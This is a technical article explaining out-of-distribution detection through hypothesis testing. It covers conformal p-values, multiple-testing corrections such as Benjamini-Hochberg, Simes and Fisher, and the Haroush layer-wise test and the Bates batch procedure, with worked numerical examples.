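# Out-of-distribution detection by multiple hypothesis testing

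## Treating an unfamiliar input as a hypothesis to be tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not come from the distribution that the model's reference data represent. An input that does come from that distribution is called in-distribution. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still assign one of those ten labels to a picture of a house number, because it has no other labels. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such pictures.

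Most detectors give each input a score and compare it with a cut-off. The hypothesis test, from statistics, is an older and stricter way to make that decision. It starts from the assumption that the input is ordinary, measures how surprising the score would be if that were true, and rejects the assumption if the score is surprising enough. Done properly, this puts a stated limit on the rate of false alarms. But a working detector usually runs many tests. It may compute a dozen scores for each input or screen thousands of inputs a day, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Multiple-testing procedures limit the errors of many tests taken together.

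Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training data as much as on the conditions the system was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is OOD because the engineers didn't plan for it. They did plan for rare European signs, but if the training set held only a few pictures of one, the model may never have learned it, which would make that sign OOD for the model too.

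### Why a classifier can be confident anyway

A neural-network classifier computes one real number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f_1, …, f_C into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C))

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. The probabilities sum to one over the known classes whatever the input is. Ordinary training pushes the network to separate the classes where it has data, but does not constrain its outputs elsewhere.

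Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 as inputs move away from the training data. ReLU units pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, the multiples eventually all stay inside one region that stretches to infinity, where each logit changes along a straight line. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear part there, the gap between the largest logit and the rest keeps growing and the confidence tends to 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a confidence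 of 0.88; ten times further out, the gap is about 20 and the confidence is 0.999999998.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, as Hein and colleagues point out. It also does not hold for every classifier. They show that networks of radial basis functions, units whose response decreases with distance from the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a suitable form to more common networks prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

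*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives what is probably the more useful explanation for images. Softmax confidence can be high for any input far from the boundary between classes, so an odd picture can be classified as a dog with high confidence even if it is nothing like a dog.

So the system needs a separate flag for unfamiliar inputs and a way to respond to it. It can abstain or, in Hein and colleagues' examples, bring in redundant sensors or ask a doctor to check the diagnosis. Other options, from Hodge and colleagues, are to switch to a safe fallback mode with reduced performance and, where flags point to a lasting change in the environment, to retrain both the model and the detector. They also warn against reading "OOD" as "unsafe", since a system can handle an unknown situation well. In reinforcement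 learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that alarms can help a system defer, halt or switch controllers, but don't guarantee safety by themselves.

### Three scores

A score is a number computed from an input, usually using the model, that is higher when the input looks more unusual. Three scores recur in the literature on combined tests.

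The Mahalanobis distance, in the version of Lee and colleagues, uses the features in a layer of the network, meaning the list of numbers f(x) that the layer produces for input x. From the training data one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix V, which records how features spread around their class means and which all classes share. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of that spread:

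score(x) = minimum over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 4/4 = 1 to the Mahalanobis score, while the same deviation in the second adds 4/0.25 = 16. Lee and colleagues negated the score, so their high values mean in-distribution. The score can be computed at any layer, so a deep network can give one score per layer for each image. Lee and colleagues combined these scores in a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression on validation examples.

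Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, objected to that kind of merging, because it relies on OOD examples, and the resulting detector does not carry over to other OOD data or other networks. Their own score looks for a mismatch between the predicted class and the activity that led to it. An image layer has several channels, each a grid of activations. Write the layer as a matrix F with one row per channel; the Gram matrix F Fᵀ then has a large entry wherever two channels are active in the same places. Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions, in which they raise every activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root afterwards, for p up to 10. For each class they record the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class. A new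 image gets the deviation

- 0, if the entry lies within the range for its predicted class;
- (min − value) / |min|, if it lies below;
- (value − max) / |max|, if it lies above.

If the recorded range is 2 to 5, a value of 6 contributes 0.2 and a value of 1 contributes 0.5. The sum over all entries and orders is the layer's Gram deviation. Sastry and Oore divide each layer's deviation by its average on validation images, then add the results across layers.

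The energy score needs only the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log( exp(f_1/T) + … + exp(f_C/T) )

where T is a positive constant, the temperature. Large logits mean low energy, and training tends to push the energy of familiar inputs down. At T = 1 the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two partly cancel, and the confidence loses information that the energy keeps. Liu and colleagues show this on a pair of images from a network that had learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image got a confidence of 1.0 and a house number got 0.99, which is no use to anyone. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

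With the cut-off set to flag 5% of in-distribution images, the energy score caught an average of 67% of images across six OOD sets, compared with 49% for softmax confidence. The energy score's detection rate ranged from 47% on pictures of textures to 92% on one set of cropped scenes. A score that works well on one kind of OOD input can be mediocre on another, which is the main reason to use several.

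### From a score to a p-value

An energy of −7.11 is alarming only if ordinary images rarely reach it. But *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses that detectors do not come with a distribution of scores for ordinary inputs or a threshold that limits false positives. Picking a threshold by looking at a plot gives no guarantee about the next input.

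Liu and colleagues choose their cut-off so that a high fraction of in-distribution data passes, and Sastry and Oore use the 95th percentile of the deviations on test images. These are sensible estimates, but the fraction of past inputs that passes can differ from the probability that a future one will. For example, if the cut-off is the largest of ten in-distribution scores, the false alarm rate on those ten is zero, but the next in-distribution input still has a one in eleven chance of scoring above it.

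Hypothesis testing closes this gap, and it needs a few definitions. The null hypothesis is the claim that the new input comes from the reference distribution. To reject it is to flag the input as OOD. The false alarm probability is the chance of flagging an in-distribution input, and the power is the chance of flagging an OOD one. A p-value is a number p, computed from the data, that is rarely small when the null hypothesis is true. Precisely, under the null hypothesis,

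P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1

Flagging an input whenever its p-value p is at most α keeps the false alarm probability at or below α, the level of the test. If we knew the exact distribution of in-distribution scores, the p-value would be the probability, under that distribution, of a score at least as large as the one observed.

A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the input is in-distribution. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023) note that a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis either, since an OOD input may have an unremarkable score. They also note that power cannot be guaranteed without some prior information about which OOD inputs might occur. The guarantees therefore cover false alarms, while power has to be measured experimentally.

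In reality nobody knows the distribution of in-distribution scores. The conformal p-value gets round this with a calibration set: n in-distribution examples that the developers hold out from training and use only to learn how large scores normally get. If their scores are S_1, …, S_n and the new input has score S, then

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S) / (n + 1)

Suppose 14 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new input's score. Then p = (1 + 14) / (999 + 1) = 15/1000 = 0.015, so the test flags the input at level 0.05 but not at level 0.01.

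This crude count satisfies the definition under the assumption of exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random quantities as exchangeable when reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though they are not independent.

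If the new input is in-distribution, its score and the n calibration scores are exchangeable. Without ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest. When it is the k-th largest, exactly k − 1 calibration scores exceed it and p = k/(n + 1). The p-value is thus equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1, so the chance that it is at most t cannot exceed t. Ties can only make p larger, so this bound still holds when they occur.

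The "+1" in the formula counts the new score along with the calibration scores. Without it, an ordinary input would get p = 0 whenever its score was the largest, which happens once in a thousand times with 999 calibration examples. The drawback is that p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

The argument does not depend on the network, the score formula or the shape of the distribution. Even a useless score gives a valid p-value, although the test then has no power. The argument fails if the developers treat calibration examples differently from new ones. For example, if they calibrate on training images, which the network has already fitted, the calibration scores are too low and ordinary new images look unfamiliar.

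The guarantee P(p ≤ t) ≤ t is also only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. A team works with one calibration set, and an unlucky one can keep the false alarm rate above α for as long as it is used. Stronger, calibration-conditional guarantees address this.

### What goes wrong with many tests

Across m independent tests at level α, the chance of at least one false rejection can reach 1 − (1 − α)^m when every null hypothesis is true. At α = 0.05, this is 23% for five tests, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. Sharing a calibration set across the tests hardly reduces this chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when m independent in-distribution points are compared with one calibrated cut-off, the chance that at least one exceeds it is at most 1 − (1 − α)^m, and approaches this value as the calibration set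 grows.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection among a family of tests. Limiting it makes sense when even one false alarm has serious consequences. It is often the wrong target for screening a large batch, because the limit becomes very strict as the batch grows. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that manually reviews transactions its system flags as unusual. The bank can tolerate some unnecessary reviews as long as most reviews are warranted.

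The false discovery rate (FDR) expresses that aim. It is the expected share of wrong rejections among all rejections, and the share counts as zero when there are no rejections. A low false alarm probability does not ensure a low FDR. Suppose a batch has 980 ordinary transactions and 20 anomalous ones, and a test at level 0.05 has 90% power. The test will flag about 18 anomalous transactions and 49 ordinary ones. Those 49 are only 5% of the ordinary transactions, as the level allows, but they make up nearly three quarters of the flagged transactions, so most of the reviews are wasted.

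### Five procedures

Let p_1, …, p_K be the p-values of K null hypotheses, and let p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(K) be the same values in increasing order.

The Bonferroni correction rejects hypothesis i when

p_i ≤ α/K

Each true hypothesis then has at most an α/K chance of being rejected. There are at most K true hypotheses, so the family-wise error rate is at most α, however the p-values depend on each other.

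The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure finds the largest i for which

p(i) ≤ i·α/K

and rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. A rough argument explains the thresholds. If a cut-off t leads to i rejections, about K·t of them at most should be false, and the false share K·t/i stays below α as long as t ≤ i·α/K. The rigorous result is that BH keeps the FDR at or below α for independent p-values, and also under a suitable kind of positive dependence.

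The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction covers every other kind of dependence. It divides the BH thresholds by a harmonic sum:

p(i) ≤ i·α / (K·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

The sum is 2.28 for five hypotheses and 5.19 for a hundred, so this insurance can cost a good deal of power.

Take the p-values 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60 at level 0.05. The 0.015 could be the one from the calibration example above.

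| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | BH threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

Bonferroni rejects one hypothesis, BH rejects three, and the corrected version rejects one. Calibration sets need to be large because a conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). With fewer than 228 calibration examples, no p-value could get under 0.0044, the first threshold in the last column.

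The other two procedures give one verdict on the global null, the hypothesis that all K null hypotheses are true. Simes' test rejects the global null when

p(i) ≤ i·α/K for at least one i

which is exactly when BH rejects anything at all. Fisher's test adds up evidence from all the p-values and rejects when

−2·(ln p_1 + … + ln p_K) ≥ χ²(2K; 1 − α)

The right-hand side is the value that a chi-square variable with 2K degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. According to Bates and colleagues, Fisher's test requires independent p-values. Simes' test is valid under the same kind of positive dependence as BH.

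Both tests reject on the five p-values in the table, but they can disagree in either direction. Five p-values of 0.10 give a Fisher sum of 23.0, above the critical value of 18.3, while Simes' test does not reject. One p-value of 0.005 and four of 0.9 give a Fisher sum of 11.4, which is too low to reject, but Simes' test rejects because 0.005 is below its threshold of 0.01 for the smallest p-value. Fisher's test suits weak evidence spread across many p-values, while Simes' test suits a strong signal in a few.

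### Where the many tests come from

OOD detection uses the same formulas in three different situations, and it is easy to apply a guarantee from one situation to another where it does not hold.

A detector may compute many scores for one input. For each score, Magesh and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the score has the distribution it has for in-distribution inputs. The system makes a single decision about the input, so it matters little which of these hypotheses fail. The hypothesis of interest is the global null, that all of them are true, and the goal is to limit the probability of a false alarm for that input. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate (FDR) can do this. When the global null is true, every rejection is wrong, so the false share of rejections is 1 if there is any rejection and 0 otherwise. The FDR is the expected value of this share, so it equals the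 probability of a false alarm. Magesh and colleagues use the harmonic sum to account for dependence between the scores, which all come from the same input.

Testing a batch of inputs is a different problem, even with only one score. Each input has its own null hypothesis and verdict, and the natural guarantee is a limit on the FDR across the batch. That limit guarantees nothing about any particular input. An in-distribution input's chance of being flagged depends on how many of the others are OOD, since more rejections raise the BH threshold for every input. The p-values depend on one another here too, but because they share a calibration set.

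Inputs may also arrive in a stream, each needing a verdict before the next one comes. BH cannot be used here because it has to sort all the p-values first. A stream procedure must set each threshold using only what has already happened. The simplest way is to divide the total level among the inputs, say α/2 for the first, α/4 for the second and so on, which bounds the family-wise error rate however long the stream runs. But this is nearly useless with conformal p-values. At α = 0.05 the sixth threshold is 0.00078, and 999 calibration examples cannot produce a p-value below 0.001, so the detector can never flag anything from the sixth input on. Workable stream procedures control the FDR instead and regain some of the level when they reject a hypothesis.

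In a stream, the choice of calibration data can also affect whether the conformal p-values are independent. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, they are independent when each new point is compared with all the points before it and then added to them, as long as the whole sequence is exchangeable, but not when every point is compared with one fixed calibration set.

A real system may well face more than one of these problems. For example, a detector may compute ten scores for each frame in a car camera's video stream. One option is to merge each frame's ten p-values into one, for example with the Simes p-value, which is the smallest value of K·p(i)/i. If the dependence between scores is unknown, this value is multiplied by the harmonic sum. The merged p-values then go to the stream procedure. They must satisfy that procedure's assumptions about dependence between frames, which can fail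 even when each merged p-value is valid on its own.

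## Combining evidence from every layer of a network: the Haroush test

A deep image classifier computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every image, and an unfamiliar image may make any of them unusual. *Statistical Testing for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test that combines these numbers into a single p-value for each image. The test does not change the trained network and needs no OOD examples. A revised version, *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022.

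### Two null hypotheses

Which channel responses are normal depends on the class. A strong response from a channel that detects wheels would be normal for a truck but odd for a cat. Haroush and colleagues therefore compare an image with reference images of one class at a time. This gives a class-conditional p-value, q^c, for the null hypothesis that the image comes from the distribution of class c.

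Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so there are two null hypotheses to choose from:

- the image comes from the distribution of at least one of the training classes;
- the image comes from the distribution of the class that the network predicts.

Rejecting the any-class hypothesis means the image looks OOD. Rejecting the predicted-class hypothesis is more ambiguous, since the image may be OOD or an ordinary one that the network misclassified.

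When different populations are pooled into one reference set, the false alarm rate for some of them can be far from the nominal level. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show this for networks that draw a box round each object they find. They group the boxes by size and by whether they touch the edge of the image. With one reference set for all boxes and a nominal level of 5%, the false alarm rate on the driving scenes of the BDD100K dataset ranged from 0% in one group to 36.6% in another. With a separate reference set for each group, it ranged from 2.6% to 5.3%. Grouping boxes by size is easier in one respect than grouping images by their true class, which, unlike the size of a box, is not visible.

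### Three reductions

For a given class c, the test boils down the feature maps, the grids of activations that the channels produce, in three steps.

1. For each channel, it summarises the feature map by one number, such as the largest activation, and ranks that number among those from reference images of class c. The p-value is two-sided, because an unfamiliar image can make a channel unusually quiet as well as unusually active.
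2. For each layer, it combines the p-values of all the channels into one value.
3. For the whole network, it combines the layer values into one statistic. It then ranks this statistic among those of held-out images of class c that have gone through the same steps, which gives q^c.

P-values put all the channels on the same scale. If the test added up raw activations instead, the channels with the largest values would dominate the sum.

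Haroush and colleagues recommend a version called Max-Simes-Fisher (MaSF), which takes the maximum of each feature map, then combines p-values using Simes' test within layers and Fisher's test across them. The choice between the two tests matters more with hundreds of p-values than with five. Suppose a layer has 500 independent channels and one of them has a p-value of 0.0001. The Simes value is then at most 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, so the layer stands out. Fisher's sum averages 1,000 for ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 45, so it would hardly register the unusual channel, which adds 18 where a typical one adds 2. If instead every channel is slightly unusual and adds 2.2 on average, no single p-value stands out, but Fisher's sum rises by 100, more than two standard deviations.

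The last step, the ranking, is what makes the p-value valid. Take a toy network with three layers, which gives an image the Simes values 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20 for the class "dog". Fisher's statistic is

−2·(ln 0.08 + ln 0.10 + ln 0.20) = 12.9

If the layers were independent, the chi-square distribution would give 12.9 a p-value of 0.045. But each layer works on the output of earlier ones, so an image that looks unusual at one layer tends to look unusual at others, and ordinary dog images reach 12.9 more often than the chi-square distribution implies. If 79 of 999 held-out dog images reach it, the p-value is (1 + 79)/1000 = 0.08, and the test does not flag the image at the 5% level. In the extreme case where the three layers always agree, the chi-square cut-off would produce 12% false alarms instead of 5%. Haroush and colleagues criticise an earlier layer-by-layer test, by Raghuram and colleagues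 (2020), for ignoring this dependence.

Another solution is to merge the p-values with a rule that is valid under any dependence between them. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) use such rules to combine p-values from three layers of language models specialised in medicine. One rule doubles the average p-value. Another, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers, here three. For the dog, these rules give 0.25 and 0.24. They don't require calibrating the combined statistic, but they have to allow for the worst possible dependence, while the ranking adapts to the network's actual dependence.

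### Two propositions

For the any-class hypothesis, the test computes a p-value for each of the k classes and keeps the largest:

q_max = max(q^1, …, q^k)

Proposition 1 states that for an in-distribution image

P(q_max ≤ α) ≤ α

The maximum of the k p-values is valid because it is never smaller than the p-value for the image's true class, which is valid by the usual rank argument. The maximum therefore cannot fall to α or below more often than that p-value does. Taking the maximum reduces power, however, because the test misses an OOD image if it looks ordinary for any one class, and with 100 classes it has 100 chances to do so.

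(As printed, the algorithm's last step counts the held-out images with a larger statistic but leaves out the "+1" in the numerator. This can add up to 1/(n + 1) to the false alarm rate, or about 0.12 percentage points with 800 images per class.)

Proposition 2 covers the cheaper option of using only the p-value for the predicted class ŷ. If y is the true class, the chance of flagging an in-distribution image satisfies

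P(q^ŷ ≤ α) ≤ α · P(ŷ = y) + P(ŷ ≠ y)

When the network is right, the test uses the right reference images and the usual limit applies. When the network takes a cat for a dog, the test compares the cat with dogs, and nothing limits the chance of a flag. The bound assumes the worst, namely that the test flags every misclassified image. At a level of 5% and with 95% accuracy, it comes to

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.0975

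or 9.75%, nearly twice the nominal level. Lowering α helps only so far, because the bound never drops below the misclassification rate of 5%. For a network that misclassifies a quarter of ordinary images, the bound at the 5% level is 28.75%. Some of these flags may be welcome, since the network was about to give a wrong answer, but as verdicts on whether the image is OOD they are false alarms.

The proof relies on a mild, unstated assumption that the true-class p-value is no more likely to be small among correctly classified images than among all images of the class. This is plausible because networks probably misclassify odd-looking images more often. Without the assumption, the bound is α plus the misclassification rate, or 10% in the example.

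Both propositions give marginal guarantees. They assume that the held-out images are drawn independently from their class, and independently of the new image and the network's training data.

### Detection results

Haroush and colleagues reused the benchmark that Lee and colleagues had built for the Mahalanobis score, including its trained networks. It has two architectures, ResNet-34 and DenseNet, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). Each of the six networks is tested on three sets of OOD images, which makes 18 pairings. Two of the sets are shrunken photographs from TinyImageNet and LSUN, and the third is SVHN for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN networks. The benchmark measures the share of OOD images that a detector catches when its cut-off flags 5% of in-distribution images.

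MaSF caught 96.4% of out-of-distribution inputs on average, compared with 94.9% for the Gram deviation, 86.1% for the Mahalanobis score and 46.7% for softmax confidence. In its worst pairing MaSF still caught 83.7%, compared with 41.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Its lead over the Gram deviation is small, and the Gram deviation did better in five pairings, four of them on DenseNet. Haroush and colleagues attribute the DenseNet results to layers passing their features on to later layers, which makes the layer values strongly correlated and Fisher's sum noisier.

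Using the whole network made a large difference. When they kept only one layer near the end, the best version caught 64.7%. They also tried every combination of the reductions, with these average detection rates:

| Within a layer | Across layers | Maximum of feature map | Mean of feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
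| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

The maximum beats the mean in every row. Fisher's test does better across layers, which suggests that an abnormality spreads through the network. Haroush and colleagues suggest that Simes' test succeeds within layers either because only a few channels react to an OOD image or because the channels are so strongly correlated that Fisher's sum gives little information. Another of their experiments favours correlation, because MaSF still caught 95.2% of OOD images when it used a random 10% of the channels. If only a few channels held the evidence, discarding 90% of all channels should have reduced detection much more.

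The benchmark is fairly easy, though. When the ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, MaSF caught 5.7% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, hardly better than flagging images at random, while softmax confidence caught 17.6%. Early layers respond to basic features that both datasets share, so including them mostly adds noise. But when the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was shown images of random noise, MaSF caught all of them and softmax confidence caught none.

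Giving the last layer more weight in Fisher's sum helped somewhat with these near-distribution images. As its weight rose from 5% to 25%, average detection between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose from 17% to 23%, while the average on the main benchmark fell from 96.7% to 94.2%. At a weight of 50%, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 detected no images from any OOD set, because the p-values were so coarse that ordinary and OOD images tied at the lowest possible value. The last layer had 100 channels, and each class had 500 reference images. Simes' test multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of channels, so a single channel beyond anything in the reference set gives a value of about 100/501 = 0.20 at best.

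Splitting the calibration data by class makes this problem worse. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), detection with class-conditional conformal p-values collapsed on two datasets with fewer than 1,400 training images each. It was strong on a third dataset, which had about 600 calibration images per class. On the two small datasets, the same networks did much better with an energy score, so the features were probably good enough.

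MaSF is also fast. Haroush and colleagues timed the scores on MobileNet-V2, a network for small devices. Over all convolutional layers, MaSF took 11.6 milliseconds per image, the Mahalanobis score 28.7 and the Gram deviation 393.6. They describe this as a 35-fold gain over the Gram deviation. The timing covers the maxima and the sorting for Simes' test but not the p-value lookups, so the real gain is smaller. MaSF also takes nearly as long as the network itself, which needs 12.4 milliseconds, although the two can partly run in parallel. The Gram matrices that make the Gram deviation so slow may not be needed. Haroush and colleagues rebuilt a simplified Gram score within their framework, and average detection rose from 89.3% to 91.7% when they replaced the matrix with a plain maximum.

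### Calibrating on training images

In their headline comparison, Haroush and colleagues estimated the null distributions from the same images that had trained the networks. This breaks the independence assumption behind the method's guarantee, and they acknowledge that no theoretical guarantee covers those p-values. The detection rates still show how well the statistic separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, because the cut-offs came from the measured false alarm rate and not from the p-values. But they don't show that flagging images at p ≤ 0.05 keeps false alarms to 5%.

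Training images give unrepresentative scores partly because the network has already fitted them and responds to them more regularly than to new images of the same class. The test also used each image twice, once to build the channels' reference distributions and again to calibrate the final statistic. When an image is ranked within a set that contains it, its own value counts as one at least as extreme, so the conformal formula gives it a p-value of at least 2/(n + 1), whereas a new image can get 1/(n + 1). Both effects lower the p-values of new images.

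The harm was limited in the benchmark. For most networks, the p-values of in-distribution images were uniformly distributed or larger, as they should be in a valid test. ResNet-34 was the exception, with p-values that were too small over part of the range. Taking the maximum over classes raises p-values, which may have hidden some of the bias.

An appendix reports a rerun that calibrated the final statistic on 800 images per class that the network had never seen, and checked the p-values on another 200 per class. The channels' reference distributions still came from training images. This may distort the channel p-values, but it distorts them in the same way for held-out and new images, so the final ranking remains fair. The p-values of the 200 images per class followed a uniform distribution, as the theory predicts.

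MaSF detected as well in the rerun as in the original experiment, catching an average of 98.1% over the same 12 pairings. But the rerun left out the six CIFAR-100 pairings because that dataset had too few held-out images per class. Those pairings were harder, with an average of 93.1% in the headline comparison, and small calibration sets hurt most there. So the evidence that MaSF is both valid and powerful comes from problems with ten classes and plenty of data.

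The standard remedy is a separate calibration set, but developers are often reluctant to give up training data for it. Lee, Park and Kang kept the training images as their reference and worked out how much this can raise the false alarm rate. In each group of boxes, the rate is at most α + δ. To find δ, they compared the share of new in-distribution boxes that score beyond a given point with the share of reference boxes that do, and took the largest excess over the unusual end of the scale. For α up to 10%, the largest δ was 5.2 percentage points, and δ was statistically significant in only two of 31 groups. This is reassuring for their detectors, but measuring δ requires ordinary images that the network has not trained on, and anyone who has those could calibrate on them instead.

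## Testing a batch of inputs against one reference set: the Bates procedure

The Haroush test gives each image its own p-value. In practice, a system tests many images, usually against the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues (*The Annals of Statistics*, 2023) showed that sharing the set makes Fisher's test invalid, but that BH still controls the false discovery rate.

The procedure needs only one score and a calibration set of n examples. When a batch of m new inputs arrives, the procedure computes a conformal p-value for each input, then uses BH to select which inputs to flag while limiting the FDR across the batch. Any score works as long as the developers fix it before they see the batch. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) relaxes this condition by training the score partly on the batch.

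### How a shared calibration set links the p-values

If the calibration examples happen to have unusually low scores, fewer of them reach the score of any new input, so every p-value in the batch comes out too small. Unusually high calibration scores make every p-value too large. The p-values of independent inputs are therefore independent for any one calibration set, but they rise and fall together from one calibration set to another.

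Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of two in-distribution inputs have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. The correlation is the same if any function is applied to both p-values, including the logarithm in Fisher's test. With 1,000 calibration examples it is about 0.001, which looks negligible.

It isn't negligible in a large batch, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Here Fisher's test has the global null that the batch contains no OOD inputs. If each of its m terms has variance v, the variance of their sum is

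m·v·(1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2)) ≈ m·v·(1 + γ), where γ = m/n

With three test inputs per calibration example, γ = 3 and the variance is four times the value used to set the chi-square cut-off, so the standard deviation is twice as large. At the 5% level, the cut-off should lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but it lies only 0.82 above, which raises the false alarm probability to 20.5%. This probability approaches 50% as γ grows. For a batch of ten inputs with 1,000 calibration examples, the same formula gives 5.1%, so small batches keep the false alarm probability close to 5% on average.

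The 20.5% figure is an average over calibration sets. For the worst tenth of them, the test rejects an ordinary batch at least 71.7% of the time.

The repair is simple once γ is known. Fisher's sum S has a mean of about 2m in an ordinary batch, so one shrinks its distance from that mean by the factor √(1 + γ) and rejects when

2m + (S − 2m)/√(1 + γ) ≥ χ²(2m; 1 − α)

Dividing the whole sum by √(1 + γ) would make the test far too cautious, because it also shrinks the mean.

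### Why BH survives

The dependence is harmless to BH because it has a particular form, positive regression dependence (PRDS). Call a set A of p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of A. The p-values are PRDS if, for every in-distribution input i and every increasing set A,

P((p_1, …, p_m) is in A | p_i = t) never falls as t rises

Roughly, a larger p-value for one ordinary input never makes large p-values elsewhere less likely.

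Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that conformal p-values with a shared calibration set have this property. Take an ordinary input, number 1, and pool its score with the n calibration scores. For every other input i, let C_i be the number of pooled scores at least as large as its own. Input 1 is equally likely to have any rank in the pool, whatever the values of C_i, so p_1 is independent of them. The actual p-value of input i ignores input 1, which gives

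- p_i = C_i/(n + 1), if input 1 scores at least as high as input i;
- p_i = (C_i + 1)/(n + 1), if it scores lower.

If the C_i stay fixed and p_1 rises, input 1 moves down the pool. This never lowers p_i, and it raises p_i by 1/(n + 1) if input 1 drops below input i.

Benjamini and Yekutieli had already proved in 2001 that BH controls the FDR under this kind of dependence. To see roughly why, suppose BH flags R inputs. Each ordinary input among them adds 1/R to the false share. If R were always the same number r, an ordinary input's p-value would fall under the threshold rα/m with probability at most rα/m, so on average the input would add at most (1/r)·(rα/m) = α/m. With m_0 ordinary inputs in the batch, the FDR would be at most m_0·α/m.

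But R varies. The total could be higher if an ordinary input tended to get a small p-value in just those batches where R is small, since each wrong flag then weighs more. Positive dependence rules this out, because small p-values tend to come together. Hence

FDR ≤ (m_0/m)·α ≤ α

The theorem assumes that scores have no ties and that the in-distribution inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration set. Consecutive video frames would violate the independence assumption. The OOD inputs may depend on one another in any way. Weighted p-values, which correct for a shift in the ordinary data, need not be PRDS.

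The factor m_0/m shows that BH is stricter than it has to be when many inputs are OOD. If 30% of them are, a target of 10% really limits the FDR to 7%. Storey's correction estimates m_0/m from the large p-values, most of which belong to ordinary inputs:

estimate = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m·(1 − λ))

If 349 of 1,000 p-values exceed λ = 0.5, the estimate is 350/500 = 0.7, and BH runs at level 0.10/0.7 ≈ 0.143 instead of 0.10. Bates and colleagues proved that this adjusted procedure controls the false discovery rate for conformal p-values, provided λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). Positive dependence alone does not guarantee this control.

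### Ten flags or none

For BH to flag k inputs, the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), has to fit under the threshold kα/m. So the number of flags, if there are any, must satisfy

k ≥ m / (α·(n + 1))

With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test inputs and a 10% target, the right-hand side is 1,000/100.1 = 9.99, so BH flags either at least ten inputs or none. If the rest of the batch looks normal, a single unusual input goes unflagged no matter how extreme it is.

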